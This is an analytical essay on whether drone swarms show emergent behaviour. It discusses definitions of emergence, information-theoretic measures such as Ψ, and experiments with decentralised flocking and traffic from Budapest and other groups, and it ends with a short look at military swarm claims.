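The Melbourne drones could cope with winds of 29 km/h but met winds more than twice as strong. Within 15 seconds of the first take-off, 45 were out of position, and some later collided. Each drone tried to return to its own position, but none could move aside for a neighbour. The pilot could have ordered them all home, but the ATSB notes that this would probably have caused many more collisions. Local rules might have prevented some of the crashes, but the motors would still have lacked the power to hold position in that wind.

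Other shows may work differently. Ingenia's *How do drone displays work?* describes drones that carry cameras and proximity sensors and share data with their neighbours. The investigators' account is better evidence about the Melbourne fleet, but a show whose drones avoid each other would combine designed paths with some interaction.

### Ducks, light shows and starlings

"Collective behaviour" is anything a group does together, including a light show, and it may involve only nominal emergence. Emergent behaviour in the more demanding sense has to come from the members' interactions. Cooperation is a poor way to tell the two apart. Vega and Nowzari point out that if a swarm is any group of agents that cooperate on a task, then a basketball team is a swarm, while starlings that form shapes as each tries to escape a predator may not be.

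They propose six conditions instead, and apply them to a starling flock, a light show and the Chicago Ducky Derby, in which more than 75,000 rubber ducks float down a river:

| Condition | Rubber ducks | Light show | Starlings |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than one member | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Similar members | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Recognisable group behaviour | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agency: members sense and act | No | No | Yes |
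| Local interactions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Decentralised, with no leader | No | No | Yes |

Only the starlings meet all six. This use of "swarm" is narrower than the everyday one, which includes light shows. Vega and Nowzari find that engineers tend to call a light show a swarm because it coordinates successfully, while biologists and psychologists tend not to because of how the coordination comes about.

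Some of the table's answers are doubtful. The Melbourne drones did not interact unless they collided, so a show like theirs should fail the fifth condition. They also have a better claim to agency than the table suggests, since each one corrected its own position and could switch to a fail-safe mode by itself. Neither change would make the show a swarm on this checklist. Vega and Nowzari treat the duck race as nominal emergence because it has no feedback, but ducks that bump into each other affect each other's motion, so a strict reading of their formula would make the race weak emergence.

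The last condition is important because drones can also interact through a central computer. If a ground station tracks all the drones and replans every path when one drifts, each drone's motion depends on the others, but the computer makes the decisions. The formula for weak emergence does not exclude this arrangement, so the requirement for decentralised control is needed to rule it out.

### Surprise, absence from the code and irreducibility

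*Design, Observation, Surprise!* (Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère, 1999) proposes a different test, in which a behaviour is emergent, roughly, if it surprises an observer who knows the local rules the designer wrote. This matches how people often use the word, and designers have good practical reasons to care whether a swarm surprises them. But the result depends on the observer. Flocking from three rules was a surprise in the 1980s and is now a standard programming exercise, although the rules have not changed. Bedau leaves this view out of his classification because it rests on a subjective reaction.

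Absence from the code is a more objective test. The one-bit agents pass it because their program contains no circle, and the agents programmed to form a circle fail. But the test is too easy to pass by itself. Each drone in the Sydney show needed only its own list of positions, so no drone's instructions described the double helix, even though a designer had put it in the full set of lists. The Melbourne collisions weren't in any flight plan either, but they were not something the group achieved. The test must therefore also require that the members' interactions produce the pattern.

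Irreducibility has the opposite fault. If only strong emergence counted, no known drone swarm would qualify, nor would starling flocks if simulating individual birds can reproduce them. Strong emergence may also not be a permanent category. Vega and Nowzari suggest that even consciousness would become weakly emergent if a simulator could one day produce it from simpler parts.

The most useful test of emergence in a drone swarm is whether its behaviour comes from interaction between drones under decentralised control. Engineers can check this, and it distinguishes a flock of starlings from a drone light show. The test does not show whether the resulting behaviour is complex, useful or new. Researchers have tried to use numerical measures to answer the separate question of how much the whole adds to its parts.

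### Does emergence depend on the observer?

Vega and Nowzari argue that two people watching the same system at the same time can disagree about whether it is emergent, because one knows more about how it works. One objection is that "emergent" then describes the observer rather than the swarm. Vega and Nowzari quote the complexity scientist Carlos Gershenson, who warned that emergence defined by surprise would be "a measure of our ignorance" and would shrink as people learned more. They share this worry and reply that a classification has to state what knowledge it assumes.

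A stronger reply is that the process behind the behaviour is a fact, whatever anyone calls it. Reading a drone's program shows whether its commands change when its neighbour moves, so someone who mistakes a scripted show for a flock is wrong about the drones. Vega and Nowzari's own formulas support this reply, since they refer to how the agents work and contain no term for an observer. An observer's knowledge affects whether they can identify the type of emergence, but not how the drones fly.

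The observer still has to decide how round a ring must be to count as milling, what counts as one member, and where to draw the system's boundary. A quadcopter is one member of a swarm, but it is also a system of four motors that a controller continually adjusts. The merry-go-round ducks look like separate agents until the observer includes the platform. Such choices are common in science and can be stated openly. Once two people agree on them, they can settle the rest by examining the drones.

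### Rules that an engineer tunes

Cases are hardest to classify when an engineer wants a particular pattern and adjusts the local rules until the group produces it. The pattern is designed, but the members' interactions still create it.

In *How the engineering of Swarming Behaviors could be drawing on Social Sciences*, Hildmann, Nockerts and colleagues compare engineering swarm behaviour to mechanism design, the branch of economics that looks for rules under which people pursuing their own interests produce a result that is good for everyone. One of their examples is a swarm that must keep revisiting every part of an area. Each robot could follow the rule "move to the nearest region that has not been visited recently", and the engineer could tune the swarm by changing what counts as "recently". Robots can also divide an area into territories without a central planner. The engineer intends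 them to spread out, but which robot ends up where depends on how they meet.

Training can take over the tuning. In PhySwarm, a system that Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Informed Modeling and Control of Emergent Behaviors in Robot Swarms*, tested in simulation and on small wheeled robots, a neural network in each robot uses local observations and memory to adjust a few settings. The robot's velocity is

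*v* = *u* − (*D*/*ρ*)∇*ρ*

where *u* combines influences such as attraction to a target and avoidance of obstacles, *ρ* is the density of robots nearby, and ∇*ρ* points towards the more crowded side. The second term therefore moves the robot away from the crowd, and *D* sets how strongly. Other settings control how readily the robot switches between phases of a task, such as searching and returning home. The network learns by trial and error from a reward for doing the task, together with a penalty for motion that departs from the team's equations for the whole swarm. One of the tasks is to travel in formation, squeeze into a line to pass through a narrow corridor, and form up again on the other side.

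This is emergence by the interaction test, because each robot responds to the robots around it and nobody assigns it a path. But the engineers chose the tasks, phases, available influences and reward. The robots work out the details of a manoeuvre that people wanted from the start. This approach can replace much central planning, but it is weak evidence that a swarm can develop abilities of its own. Searches that set no target behaviour would be a more direct way to look for such abilities.

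A single swarm can also combine designed and emergent behaviour. The Toulouse team designed each drone's evasion but not the group's 180-degree turn, so it makes more sense to ask whether a particular manoeuvre is emergent than whether the whole swarm is.

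## Can emergence be measured?

A drone's program shows whether it responds to its neighbours, but not how much the group gains from those responses. Some researchers measure the gain by comparing a swarm's performance with that of robots working independently. Others compare how well they can predict the group's next behaviour from data on the whole group and from data on each member separately.

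### A baseline of independent robots

Harwell and Gini (2020), in *Improved Swarm Engineering*, treat emergence as a positive value of

*P*(*N*) − *P*₀(*N*)

where *P*(*N*) is the performance of *N* interacting robots and *P*₀(*N*) is the performance of an equivalent swarm of *N* independent robots. Performance can be anything that rises as the swarm does better, such as the area it searches in an hour. If ten drones search 12 hectares an hour when they ignore each other and 15 when they interact, the difference is 3 hectares.

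The baseline needs the same number of robots as the interacting group. Compared with a single drone that searches 1.5 hectares an hour, the interacting group of ten does ten times as well, but most of that gain comes from the extra drones. Interaction can also make the group perform worse than the baseline, because robots that try to coordinate may get in each other's way. In one illustration by Harwell and Gini, interaction improves performance only once the swarm has 50 robots.

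Harwell and Gini look for emergence in swarms that finish a task faster than a perfect division of work would allow. They don't accept success at a complex task as evidence, because a single robot could also put up a building, given enough time. If one robot needs 100 minutes for a task, ten robots that divide the work perfectly need 10. Finishing in 8 minutes would indicate emergence, while 12 would be unremarkable because some crowding is expected. Harwell and Gini also exclude "programmed" emergence, in which a designer gives the robots behaviours that simply add up to the desired result.

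The building example suggests a second test, which compares two sizes of the same swarm:

*E* = *P*(*N*₂) − (*N*₂/*N*₁) × *P*(*N*₁)

A positive *E* means that performance grows faster than the number of robots, which is a harder test than outperforming independent drones. Suppose that 20 interacting drones search 26 hectares an hour and 20 independent ones search 20. Interaction adds 6 hectares, but *E* is 26 − 2 × 15, or −4, because each drone has less unsearched ground to find and so contributes less than in a smaller group.

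Neither test identifies the source of the gain. A ground computer that gave every drone its own strip of land might also raise the total from 12 hectares to 15, but that would be designed coordination. When independent robots cannot do a task, such as lifting a heavy beam, *P*₀ is zero and even a fully scripted lift gets a positive score. A performance test therefore also needs a check that the drones interact under decentralised control.

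### Information, redundancy and synergy

Researchers can't easily use a performance test to measure emergence in a flock of starlings, because the flock has no obvious task. They can still use information theory, which requires only a record of what the members did.

The mutual information between two things is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. It is usually measured in bits, where one bit is enough to answer a question with two equally likely answers. If two lamps are each on half the time, looking at one gives 1 bit of information about the other when they always match and 0 bits when they are independent.

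Mutual information alone does not show how information is shared among several sources. *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (Liardi, Down and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two letters. If one contains an encrypted message and the other explains how to decrypt it, neither is useful without the other. This is synergy, information that the parts carry together but none carries alone. If both letters contain the same plain message, the information is redundant. *Greater than the parts* (Mediano, Rosas and colleagues, 2021) notes that eyesight involves both kinds. Either eye can see colour, but some information about depth comes only from combining the two.

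For two sources, the total information about a target has four parts:

total = redundancy + unique to source 1 + unique to source 2 + synergy

Researchers can calculate the mutual information for each of two sources and for both together. That gives three equations for four unknowns, so they need an extra rule to define one of the parts, usually redundancy. The number of parts also grows so fast that a full decomposition becomes impractical at about six sources, which is fewer than most swarms have.

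### The measure Ψ

Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020), in *Reconciling emergences*, devised a test that avoids both problems. An observer first chooses a feature of the group, *V*, that can be worked out from the members' states, such as the flock's centre of mass. The test then compares how well the feature and the individual members predict the feature's value a moment later, *V*′:

Ψ = *I*(*V*; *V*′) − [*I*(*X*₁; *V*′) + *I*(*X*₂; *V*′) + … + *I*(*X*ₙ; *V*′)]

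Here *I* is mutual information and *X*₁ to *X*ₙ are the present states of the *n* members. The computation required grows only linearly with *n*.

A Ψ value above zero is enough to show what Rosas and colleagues call causal emergence, in which the feature has predictive power that no single member has. When the data come from observation alone, "causal" refers only to prediction. A negative value is inconclusive because the sum includes information shared by several members more than once, which makes Ψ too low and can hide synergy.

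Parity gives the clearest positive case. Three drones each carry a lamp that is on or off at random, and the feature is whether the number of lit lamps is even. The lamps keep changing, but never in a way that changes the parity. The current parity therefore predicts the future parity perfectly, providing 1 bit of information. A single lamp provides no information about the future parity, because the other two are as likely to make the total even as odd. Ψ is therefore 1 − (0 + 0 + 0), or 1 bit. If the parity persisted only nine times in ten, Ψ would be about 0.53 bits.

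Now suppose that all three lamps are on together or off together, with equal probability, and stay that way. The feature is their common setting. It again carries 1 bit about its own future, but each lamp also carries that bit, so Ψ = 1 − (1 + 1 + 1) = −2. The correct answer would be 0 because there is no synergy here, but the formula subtracts the shared bit three times instead of once.

### Correcting the double counting

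In *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems*, Sas, Rosas and colleagues (2026) add the surplus back. Their first correction is

Ψ₁ = Ψ + (*n* − 1) × *R*

where *R* is the information that all *n* members share about the feature's future. For the three matching lamps, *R* is 1 bit, so Ψ₁ is −2 + 2 × 1, or 0. In the parity case the lamps share nothing, and the score stays at 1. Further corrections deal with information that smaller groups of members share.

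The drawback is that researchers must now choose a redundancy function, the rule for calculating *R*. Sas and colleagues use minimum mutual information, which sets *R* to the information carried by the least informative member.

They tried the correction on ten simulated birds that follow Reynolds' three rules. The birds moved on a square with wrap-around edges, and the feature was their centre of mass. The team kept attraction and alignment constant and ran 20 simulations at each of three strengths of avoidance:

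| Avoidance | What the birds do | Ψ | After the first correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Circle rigidly | −1.39 | 0.66 |
| 0.1 | Form a loose, shifting flock | 0.63 | 0.777 |
| 0.2 | Fly almost at random | 0.335 | Barely changed |

The correction turned an inconclusive result for rigid circling into a positive one. The uncorrected score was low because the birds move so similarly that their motions carry much of the same information. It also varied greatly between runs, with a standard deviation of 1.65.

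Sas and colleagues found a similar result in real fish. They analysed recordings of six groups of ten ayu, a Japanese fish, in a shallow tank. The average Ψ was −0.01 before the correction and 0.98 after it.

The results for the simulated birds are less stable than they appear in the table. In 2020, Rosas and colleagues found a positive Ψ only at intermediate avoidance and reported that the test failed at high avoidance, where the centre of mass is hard to predict. Sas and colleagues reused the earlier parameters and random seeds but got a positive score at the highest setting. When they applied every correction, the ranking also changed, and rigid circling scored as more emergent than the loose flock. They describe this as emergence driven by redundancy, and want to test more settings and kinds of movement before drawing a firm conclusion.

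The algebra suggests a simpler explanation. With minimum mutual information as the redundancy function, all the corrections together reduce the formula to

*I*(*V*; *V*′) − the largest *I*(*X*ⱼ; *V*′)

One measure of emergence is how much better the future of a group feature, such as its centre of mass, can be predicted from the feature itself than from the best single member. Birds that circle rigidly can score highly without doing anything complicated, because their centre of mass moves slowly and is easy to predict.

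### Two lamps that never interact

The choice of feature matters even without any correction. For example, someone could toss a coin for each of two lamps in different cities, switch that lamp on or off accordingly, and never touch it again.

If the feature is the pair of settings, it carries 2 bits about its own future and each lamp carries 1 bit about that future, so Ψ is 0. If the feature is whether the number of lit lamps is even, it carries 1 bit about its own future and each lamp carries none, so Ψ is 1. The second result meets the criterion for emergence, although neither lamp affects the other. A positive Ψ therefore does not prove that the members interact. It also cannot distinguish a flock from a replay of the flock's recorded paths, since the data are the same.

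The choice of redundancy function can also change the result. When the feature is the pair of settings, each lamp carries 1 bit about a different city, but minimum mutual information treats these as 1 shared bit. The first correction then raises Ψ from 0 to 1. Liardi and colleagues describe this as the known weakness of the function, which compares amounts of information and ignores their content. They count at least 19 approaches to the decomposition, with no consensus on the best, and some properties researchers want from such a measure are incompatible.

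Sas and colleagues reply that different functions tend to give qualitatively similar results in practice. This has some support, since minimum mutual information agrees with several alternatives when two sources with bell-curve statistics predict a single quantity, but that case doesn't cover a flock of ten.

The score also depends on what counts as a part. If an observer describes the two lamps by the setting of the first and by whether they match, parity becomes one of the parts and Ψ falls from 1 to 0. Mediano and colleagues see no fault in this, because a theory about parts and wholes should give a different answer when the parts change. The problem is fairly mild for drones, as few people would divide a swarm into anything but individual drones.

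Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems*, list the need to choose a feature beforehand as a limitation of Ψ. They also review an older measure by the neuroscientist Erik Hoel and colleagues, which compares how strongly a system's present state determines its next one at two levels of detail. By this measure, emergence occurs if the present state determines the next more strongly in the coarse description than in the detailed one. The measure requires no redundancy function, but someone still has to choose the coarse description or search for the best one, which is difficult in a large system. Rosas and colleagues object that it gives weight to changes the system could make but never makes.

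### Should claims about AI depend on these measures?

*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) argues that AI researchers use "emergence" and "synergy" too loosely. The words may refer to interactions inside one neural network, to a team of AI agents that outperforms its members, or to a person who does better with an AI system than either would alone. Without a common standard, nobody can compare such claims or properly dispute them. Riedl and Rosas propose counting a system's behaviour as emergent only if its parts carry synergistic information about an outcome that matters for the task.

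This would be an improvement on informal claims about drone swarms. It would rule out counting the parity of some lamps as an impressive result unless the parity mattered to the mission. It would also make researchers separate redundancy from synergy, which people often want from a swarm at once. Riedl and Rosas point out that redundancy makes a system robust, whereas synergy is efficient but fragile. When all three lamps match, any one of them is enough to recover the message, but the parity is lost as soon as one lamp fails. A swarm designed to survive the loss of drones needs plenty of redundancy, which lowers the uncorrected Ψ.

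Riedl and Rosas answer the objection that simpler measures would be enough by saying that they don't want to replace those measures, and that their framework is useful mainly for clarifying what each one captures. They also concede that the theory does not determine the parts, the target, the timescale or the redundancy function, and ask researchers to justify these choices and check whether the result holds under different ones.

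That concession weakens their description of the criterion as precise and falsifiable. Four open choices give a researcher who wants to find emergence many chances to do so. The claim becomes falsifiable only after the researcher has fixed the choices, preferably before analysing the data. The proposal is therefore more convincing as a rule for reporting than as a definition of emergence.

It also needs a lot of data. Riedl (2025) warns in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* that short records inflate estimates of information and can produce false positives, and guards against this by comparing each score with scores from shuffled data. Sas and colleagues had 10,000 video frames for each group of fish, whereas each run of the alignment test near Bordeaux provided only about 60 position readings per drone at each setting.

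### A high score and a high ability

Even a reliable score would not show that a swarm is good at anything. The three lamps with a persistent parity, for example, score a full bit but do nothing useful.

Ψ can also be negative when a swarm has gained a real ability. Suppose ten drones pool their independent estimates of a direction, as in the many-wrongs principle. If the errors vary as much as the direction itself, and both follow a bell curve, each drone carries 0.5 bits about the direction and all ten together carry about 1.73. Ψ subtracts the drones' individual total of 5 bits from this, which gives about −3.3. The score is negative because the drones' information overlaps so much.

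*The Causally Emergent Alignment Hypothesis* (Pigozzi and Levin, 2026) compares a related emergence score with success in learning. Pigozzi and Levin trained single agents on six tasks, from keeping a pendulum upright to surviving in Crafter, a game similar to Minecraft. They treated the artificial neurons in each agent's network as the parts. They then measured, on a scale from −1 to 1, whether the score changed over time in the direction associated with higher reward. The result was between 0.35 and 1.00 in five tasks, but −0.95 in Crafter. They suggest this may be because Crafter requires longer exploration. From moment to moment, the emergence score had almost no relation to reward.

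The emergence score from the first fifth of training predicted the final reward better than any one of several standard measures of the network's activity. Combining those measures gave better predictions than the emergence score in four of the six tasks. Pigozzi and Levin say their results cannot establish whether emergence drives learning. The experiment also involved no swarms, so it is only indirect evidence about drones.

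Measuring how well a swarm copes when conditions change would be more informative about autonomous intelligence. Harwell and Gini measure this separately from emergence. They record a swarm's performance over time under ideal conditions and again under worse ones, such as gusts that slow the robots down, then calculate the distance between the two curves. A perfectly adaptable swarm would produce the same curve both times. The test can show whether a swarm handles situations it was not built for, as long as the tester chooses conditions the designer did not plan for.

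## How much do today's drone swarms decide for themselves?

A drone swarm can show abilities of its own only in the decisions left to it. Engineers may set the destinations and let the drones choose their routes, or a ground computer may supply the position data that the drones use for every choice. The best evidence about which decisions the drones make themselves comes from Vásárhelyi's group at Eötvös Loránd University (ELTE) in Budapest, which has published the rules and flight records of its swarms. Armed forces and their suppliers have published far less about theirs.

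### Ten drones outdoors

*Outdoor flocking and formation flight with autonomous aerial robots* (Vásárhelyi, Virágh et al., 2014) presented the first decentralised quadcopter flock to fly stably outdoors, with up to ten members. One team had already flown 20 miniature quadcopters indoors, but a central computer calculated their instructions. Another had flown ten fixed-wing drones outdoors, each at its own height, so they had little need to avoid each other. In the latest flights by Vásárhelyi's Budapest team, the drones all flew at the same height and had to avoid each other.

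Each drone weighed about a kilogram and carried a small computer, a satellite receiver and a radio. It broadcast its position and velocity ten times a second and calculated its next velocity from the other drones' messages. The drones could not see each other and relied entirely on these messages, which typically had a range of 50 to 100 metres.

People chose the flight area, height and speed. For some flights they also chose a formation, such as a grid, a line or a rotating ring, which the drones kept while following a moving target. The flock was decentralised because it could fly without the ground station, but operators there monitored it and could change its settings in flight or make every drone land at any time.

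The main difficulty was delay. Each drone received its neighbours' positions about 0.4 seconds late, and the whole control system lagged about 1.5 seconds behind a new velocity command. A drone that reacts to old positions brakes too late and then overcorrects, and its neighbours react late to the overcorrection. Vásárhelyi and colleagues compare the resulting oscillations to motorway jams that form without an obstruction because drivers take about a second to react. They damped the oscillations by making nearby drones match velocities, but the flock still wobbled and could not fly faster than 4 metres per second.

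### The rules for thirty drones

Four years later the group flew 30 quadcopters at up to 8 metres per second. The drones again flew at a single height, with no central computer. In the model that Vásárhelyi, Virágh and colleagues (2018) describe in *Optimized flocking of autonomous drones in confined environments*, each drone adds up five velocities to get its next target velocity:

**v** = **v**(forward) + **v**(repulsion) + **v**(alignment) + **v**(walls) + **v**(obstacles)

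The forward term keeps the drone moving in its present direction at the speed people have set. Repulsion is zero beyond a certain distance and grows steadily as a neighbour comes closer. Alignment reduces differences in velocity between neighbours. The last two terms steer the drone away from walls and obstacles. The program places an imaginary drone at the nearest point of each wall, flying inwards, and the real drone turns back by aligning with it. For obstacles, the imaginary drone flies outwards.

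The model leaves out Reynolds' cohesion rule, so nothing in it pulls distant drones together. The group stays together because it flies inside boundaries set by people. In open sky, the same drones might drift apart.

The improvement over 2014 came mostly from the alignment term. A drone can only brake so hard, so a large difference in velocity is harmless between drones 50 metres apart and dangerous at 5 metres. The model therefore sets a limit on the difference, based on how quickly a drone could stop:

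*D* = √(2*ar* − *a*²/*p*²)

Here *r* is the distance left before the point where the two drones should have stopped approaching each other, *a* is the braking rate, and *p* controls the gentler final approach. When *r* is less than *a*/*p*², the limit is *p* × *r*. For example, if *a* is 4 metres per second squared and *p* is 2 per second, the velocities may differ by 8.7 metres per second with 10 metres left, by 4.5 with 3 metres left, and by 1 with half a metre left. The alignment term acts only on differences above the limit, and it always allows a small difference, even when the limit is lower. Faster drones therefore begin to adjust at a greater distance, which the 2014 rules did not allow for.

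### An evolutionary search for eleven settings

The model has 11 adjustable settings, and the best value of each depends on the others. Trying just five values of each would take almost 49 million simulations, so the group used an evolutionary algorithm instead. It generated 100 sets of values, tested each on 100 simulated drones for ten simulated minutes, and used the more successful sets to choose the next 100. After 150 rounds, or 15,000 simulations, it had found good settings. Each search took two to six days on a supercomputer.

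The simulation included the problems that had affected the real drones. Messages arrived a second late, position readings contained errors, random disturbances imitated wind, and the drones could not accelerate instantly. Settings that worked only without these problems therefore scored badly.

The score, which evolutionary researchers call a fitness function, multiplies six numbers between 0 and 1:

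*F* = *F*(speed) × *F*(collisions) × *F*(contact) × *F*(groups) × *F*(walls) × *F*(agreement)

A flock scores well if it flies close to the chosen speed, avoids collisions, leaves few drones out of contact, doesn't break into very small groups, stays inside the walls, and keeps the drones in each group heading the same way. The six scores are multiplied, so a high score on one cannot make up for a low score on another. A flock that gets 1 on five counts and 0.1 on the sixth scores 0.1 overall, although its average would be 0.85.

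The simulation penalises collisions especially heavily. It counts any two drones less than 3 metres apart as colliding. If one pair among the 100 drones stayed that close for about 90 seconds of the ten minutes, the collision number would drop to a quarter.

The best flocks scored 0.92 at 4 metres per second, 0.87 at 6 and 0.80 at 8. They lost points only on speed and agreement, which a flock cannot keep perfect while turning at a wall. When the group ran the same settings 100 more times with fresh random noise, the averages fell to between 0.73 and 0.81, and drones occasionally collided. The engineers therefore strengthened the repulsion and alignment by hand before the real flights, even though this made the flock sparser and more sluggish.

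The researchers had expected drones to need a strong push at close range, but the search favoured a gentler push that starts further away. This result is useful, but the swarm did not discover it. People wrote the terms and defined a good flock, a computer ran the search before take-off, and the drones flew with the values they were given.

### What the thirty drones settled in flight

Each drone calculated its velocity on board and sent it to its autopilot 20 times a second. On average, only about 40 to 80% of the messages from nearby drones arrived, and positions could be wrong by 2 or 3 metres. The flock still flew for 10 to 15 minutes at a time without a collision.

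In an empty square arena, the flock settled into shuttling between opposite corners on some flights and circling on others. Neither pattern is in the rules, and no operator chose between them. Among obstacles, the flock split and its paths became much more varied. These manoeuvres are emergent by the interaction test, and the drones also decided which way to turn and when.

The obstacles, however, were only coordinates stored in the drones' memory, so the drones did not have to detect them. In a later account of the experiment, Vásárhelyi and colleagues describe the arena as having "virtual GPS walls and obstacles". The experiment is strong evidence that 30 drones can coordinate their movements in wind and with poor radio contact, but it did not test whether they could make sense of an unfamiliar place.

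### Why traffic is a different problem

Members of a flock can resolve most of their conflicts by flying the same way, but this doesn't work for drones delivering parcels to different addresses. If each drone aligned with its neighbours, the group would travel together smoothly, but most of the parcels would not reach the right address.

*Coordinated dense aerial traffic with self-driving drones* (Balázs and Vásárhelyi, 2018) describes traffic as much more complicated than flying in synchrony, but says it had attracted less attention. Drones in a flock come into conflict only near walls and obstacles, whereas in traffic any two drones whose routes cross have a conflict, and resolving it may push one of them into the path of a third.

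In *Decentralized traffic management of autonomous drones* (2023), Balázs, Vicsek and colleagues had each drone look only a little way ahead and recalculate constantly. They did this because a central computer could work out routes that never clash, but the exact problem is NP-hard, which in practice means the calculation can grow explosively with the number of drones. Wind or a lost message can also spoil a central plan after take-off.

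### A hundred drones with separate destinations

The group tested this method with 100 quadcopters. Each flew to a random point on a circle of 125-metre radius, and received another when it arrived. The drones used two layers of airspace 14 metres apart, and the direction of a trip determined its layer. Each drone broadcast its position, velocity and destination ten times a second.

A drone begins its calculation with the simplest plan, which is to fly straight to its destination at full speed. It then checks its neighbours for threats. A neighbour counts as a threat only if all of these conditions hold:

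- The two drones are on course to pass too close to each other.
- They are approaching faster than the drone could safely handle by braking.
- The drone is itself moving towards the neighbour, at least partly.
- They would get too close before the end of the period the drone is planning for, which at first is the time it needs to reach its destination.

If there are several threats, the drone deals with the most urgent first. It looks for velocities that avoid the conflict, are no faster than before, and pass the neighbour on the same side as the old plan. It then chooses the one that preserves most of its original motion, checks it for threats, and repeats until none remain.

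Repulsion and alignment remain as a backup. The drone aligns only with neighbours that pose a serious danger, or with those that pose a moderate danger if matching their velocity would not take it away from its destination. When several drones are heading for almost the same spot, those further from it wait their turn. Balázs and colleagues found the broadcast destinations crucial for efficiency, because a drone that knows where its neighbours are going can predict their movements better.

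Balázs and colleagues recovered flight records from 97 of the drones and report no collisions in the whole flight. In the 400 seconds they analysed, drones came within 3 metres of each other a few times but never closer than 1.5 metres, and the group advises anyone repeating the experiment to use a wider margin. On average, the drones advanced towards their destinations at 3.57 metres per second, compared with a set travel speed of 6. The simulator was a good guide to the real traffic, as it had given an average of 3.52 with the same settings.

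The drones decided who would swerve, slow down or wait. Their destinations were drawn at random, and people wrote the rules for giving way. The ground station also sent the drones corrections to their satellite-based positions throughout the flight. Vásárhelyi told ABC News that the station is dispensable, which is true of the method, but without the corrections the drones would have needed more space between them.

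The method also assumes that all the drones cooperate. Balázs and colleagues call each drone's choices altruistic, and say that they benefit everyone as long as all the drones follow the common rules. A bird or someone else's drone would not broadcast its destination as these drones do.

### How much did the interaction help?

The traffic simulations include the kind of baseline that Harwell and Gini recommend. The group simulated 100 drones that ignored each other and 100 that followed the traffic rules. At the density that gave the most arrivals, the rules reduced the risk of collision by a factor of about 2,500.

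Interaction also slowed the traffic. At that density the interacting drones made 1.96 arrivals a second, compared with about 3.1 if they had flown straight at their full 8 metres per second without braking. Whether interaction improved the swarm's performance therefore depends on the measure, because it made the traffic far safer but slower, as one would expect of any sensible traffic rule.

The better-supported figure for the largest simulation is 5,000 drones. The article by Balázs and colleagues reports detailed results for that number, and ELTE's *Safe Drone Traffic in Smart Cities of the Future* also gives it, but the group's own web page about the article gives 2,500. The 5,000 drones flew in a single flat layer, although ABC News describes the simulations as three-dimensional.

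In simulation, 5,000 drones with the same average space per drone as a swarm of 100 made progress at almost the same speed, which is impressive for a system with no central planner. However, collisions were about 270 times as frequent, or roughly five times as many per drone. The researchers say wider spacing would reduce the risk but also the number of arrivals.

### Finding positions without outside help

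In all these flights, each drone got its position from satellites and the other drones' positions by radio. This is reasonable in an open field, but in a forest or a damaged building the drones would have to work out much more from their own sensors. Recent experiments have only partly achieved this.

*GO-Flock* (Tan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) addresses a problem that Reynolds' boids also had, where opposite accelerations cancel out. A drone can get stuck this way if a tree stands directly between it and its goal. GO-Flock uses a depth image, in which each point records a distance, to pick a temporary target beside the obstacle. The drone flies to that target while keeping a suitable distance from its neighbours.

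Tan and colleagues report flocking nine drones, six real and three virtual, in a simulated forest. The real drones flew in a clear space while a computer generated the depth images they would have received among the trees, and radio equipment located them. Each drone had its own flocking program, but all the programs ran on one workstation, which sent velocity commands to the drones. As in the Toulouse flights, no program planned for the group, but a failure of the workstation would have stopped the whole flock. The images left out the other drones, so the flights did not test whether a drone could tell a neighbour from a branch. The team presents the system as a proof of concept and intends to develop a fully decentralised version.

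*Distributed Stochastic Optimal Control for Pattern-Oriented Swarms* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a swarm that forms a shape people choose. Each drone finds its own place in the shape by moving towards parts that are still empty. In simulation, 30 drones formed a letter A and covered 97.5% of it. When the team removed half of them at random, the rest spread out to fill the gaps, whereas a light show would have needed a new plan. The remaining drones covered 93.9% of the letter, compared with about 83% for two simpler methods.

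Indoors, 15 Crazyflie drones formed the letters A, E, R and O, while motion-capture cameras measured their positions 120 times a second. Outdoors, the team flew four larger drones that located themselves with their own laser scanners, did their calculations on board and exchanged predicted paths by radio. These drones found their positions more independently than those in any of the Budapest flights, but there were four of them instead of 100.

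| Swarm | Where positions came from | What people set | What the drones' programs settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budapest, 10 drones | Satellites | Area, height, speed and any formation | Spacing and shared heading |
| Budapest, 30 drones | Satellites | Rules, speed, virtual walls and obstacles | When and which way to turn |
| Budapest, 100 drones | Satellites, with ground corrections | Traffic rules and the random draw of destinations | Who swerves, slows or waits |
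| GO-Flock, 6 real drones | Radio equipment | Shared goal | Ways round simulated trees |
| Zhang's team, 15 indoors | Outside cameras | Letters and their order | Who fills which part |
| Zhang's team, 4 outdoors | Their own laser scanners | Shapes to form | Positions and avoidance |

In everyday practice, people who deploy several drones still generally control them centrally over mobile networks, according to *Innovation From Above* (2026) from the German research organisation Fraunhofer. Fraunhofer is developing a decentralised radio network that should be harder to disrupt.

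### The Perdix test

The best-known military swarm is Perdix, a group of small fixed-wing drones that the US military tested in 2016. The Department of Defense announced in January 2017 that 103 autonomous drones had performed adaptive formation flying, and published a video.

Vásárhelyi and colleagues examined these claims in 2018. Judging from the video, they thought the drones received a set of targets beforehand, chose one together, and then each flew there individually. The drones also circled a common point, but at different heights, which makes collisions much easier to avoid. The military had released no details of how the drones communicated, who controlled them or whether they could avoid each other, so the researchers concluded that nobody could reliably assess the work. Balázs and colleagues said that a US Air Force video of 100 small fixed-wing drones, apparently from the same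 test, could not count as a scientific result.

Caution is justified because film cannot show whether the drones voted by radio, followed one drone's decision or received the target from a computer elsewhere. The Perdix test shows that the military could fly more than 100 small drones together, but it reveals little about how much the drones decided for themselves.

### Software that recommends, people who approve

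By 2026 the war in Ukraine had produced much more experience with autonomous drones, but not necessarily with swarms. Fink and Westlake (2026), in *NATO Drones*, write that Ukraine already uses swarm systems. In the one they describe, several drones share information, and software helps determine which is best placed to continue the mission. An operator assesses what the drones have found, confirms the target and decides whether to attack.

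In this account, the software recommends what a dispatcher might otherwise recommend. Fink and Westlake also say that the drones can divide tasks when communications are disrupted, which would require the drones to make some decisions on board. Fink and Westlake don't explain whether the drones negotiate this division or follow a plan from a central computer.

Fink and Westlake develop such systems, so they have an interest in presenting them as successful. They report that software from the company Swarmer has supported more than 100,000 combat missions since April 2024. This suggests wide use, but they do not say how many involved drones coordinating with each other.

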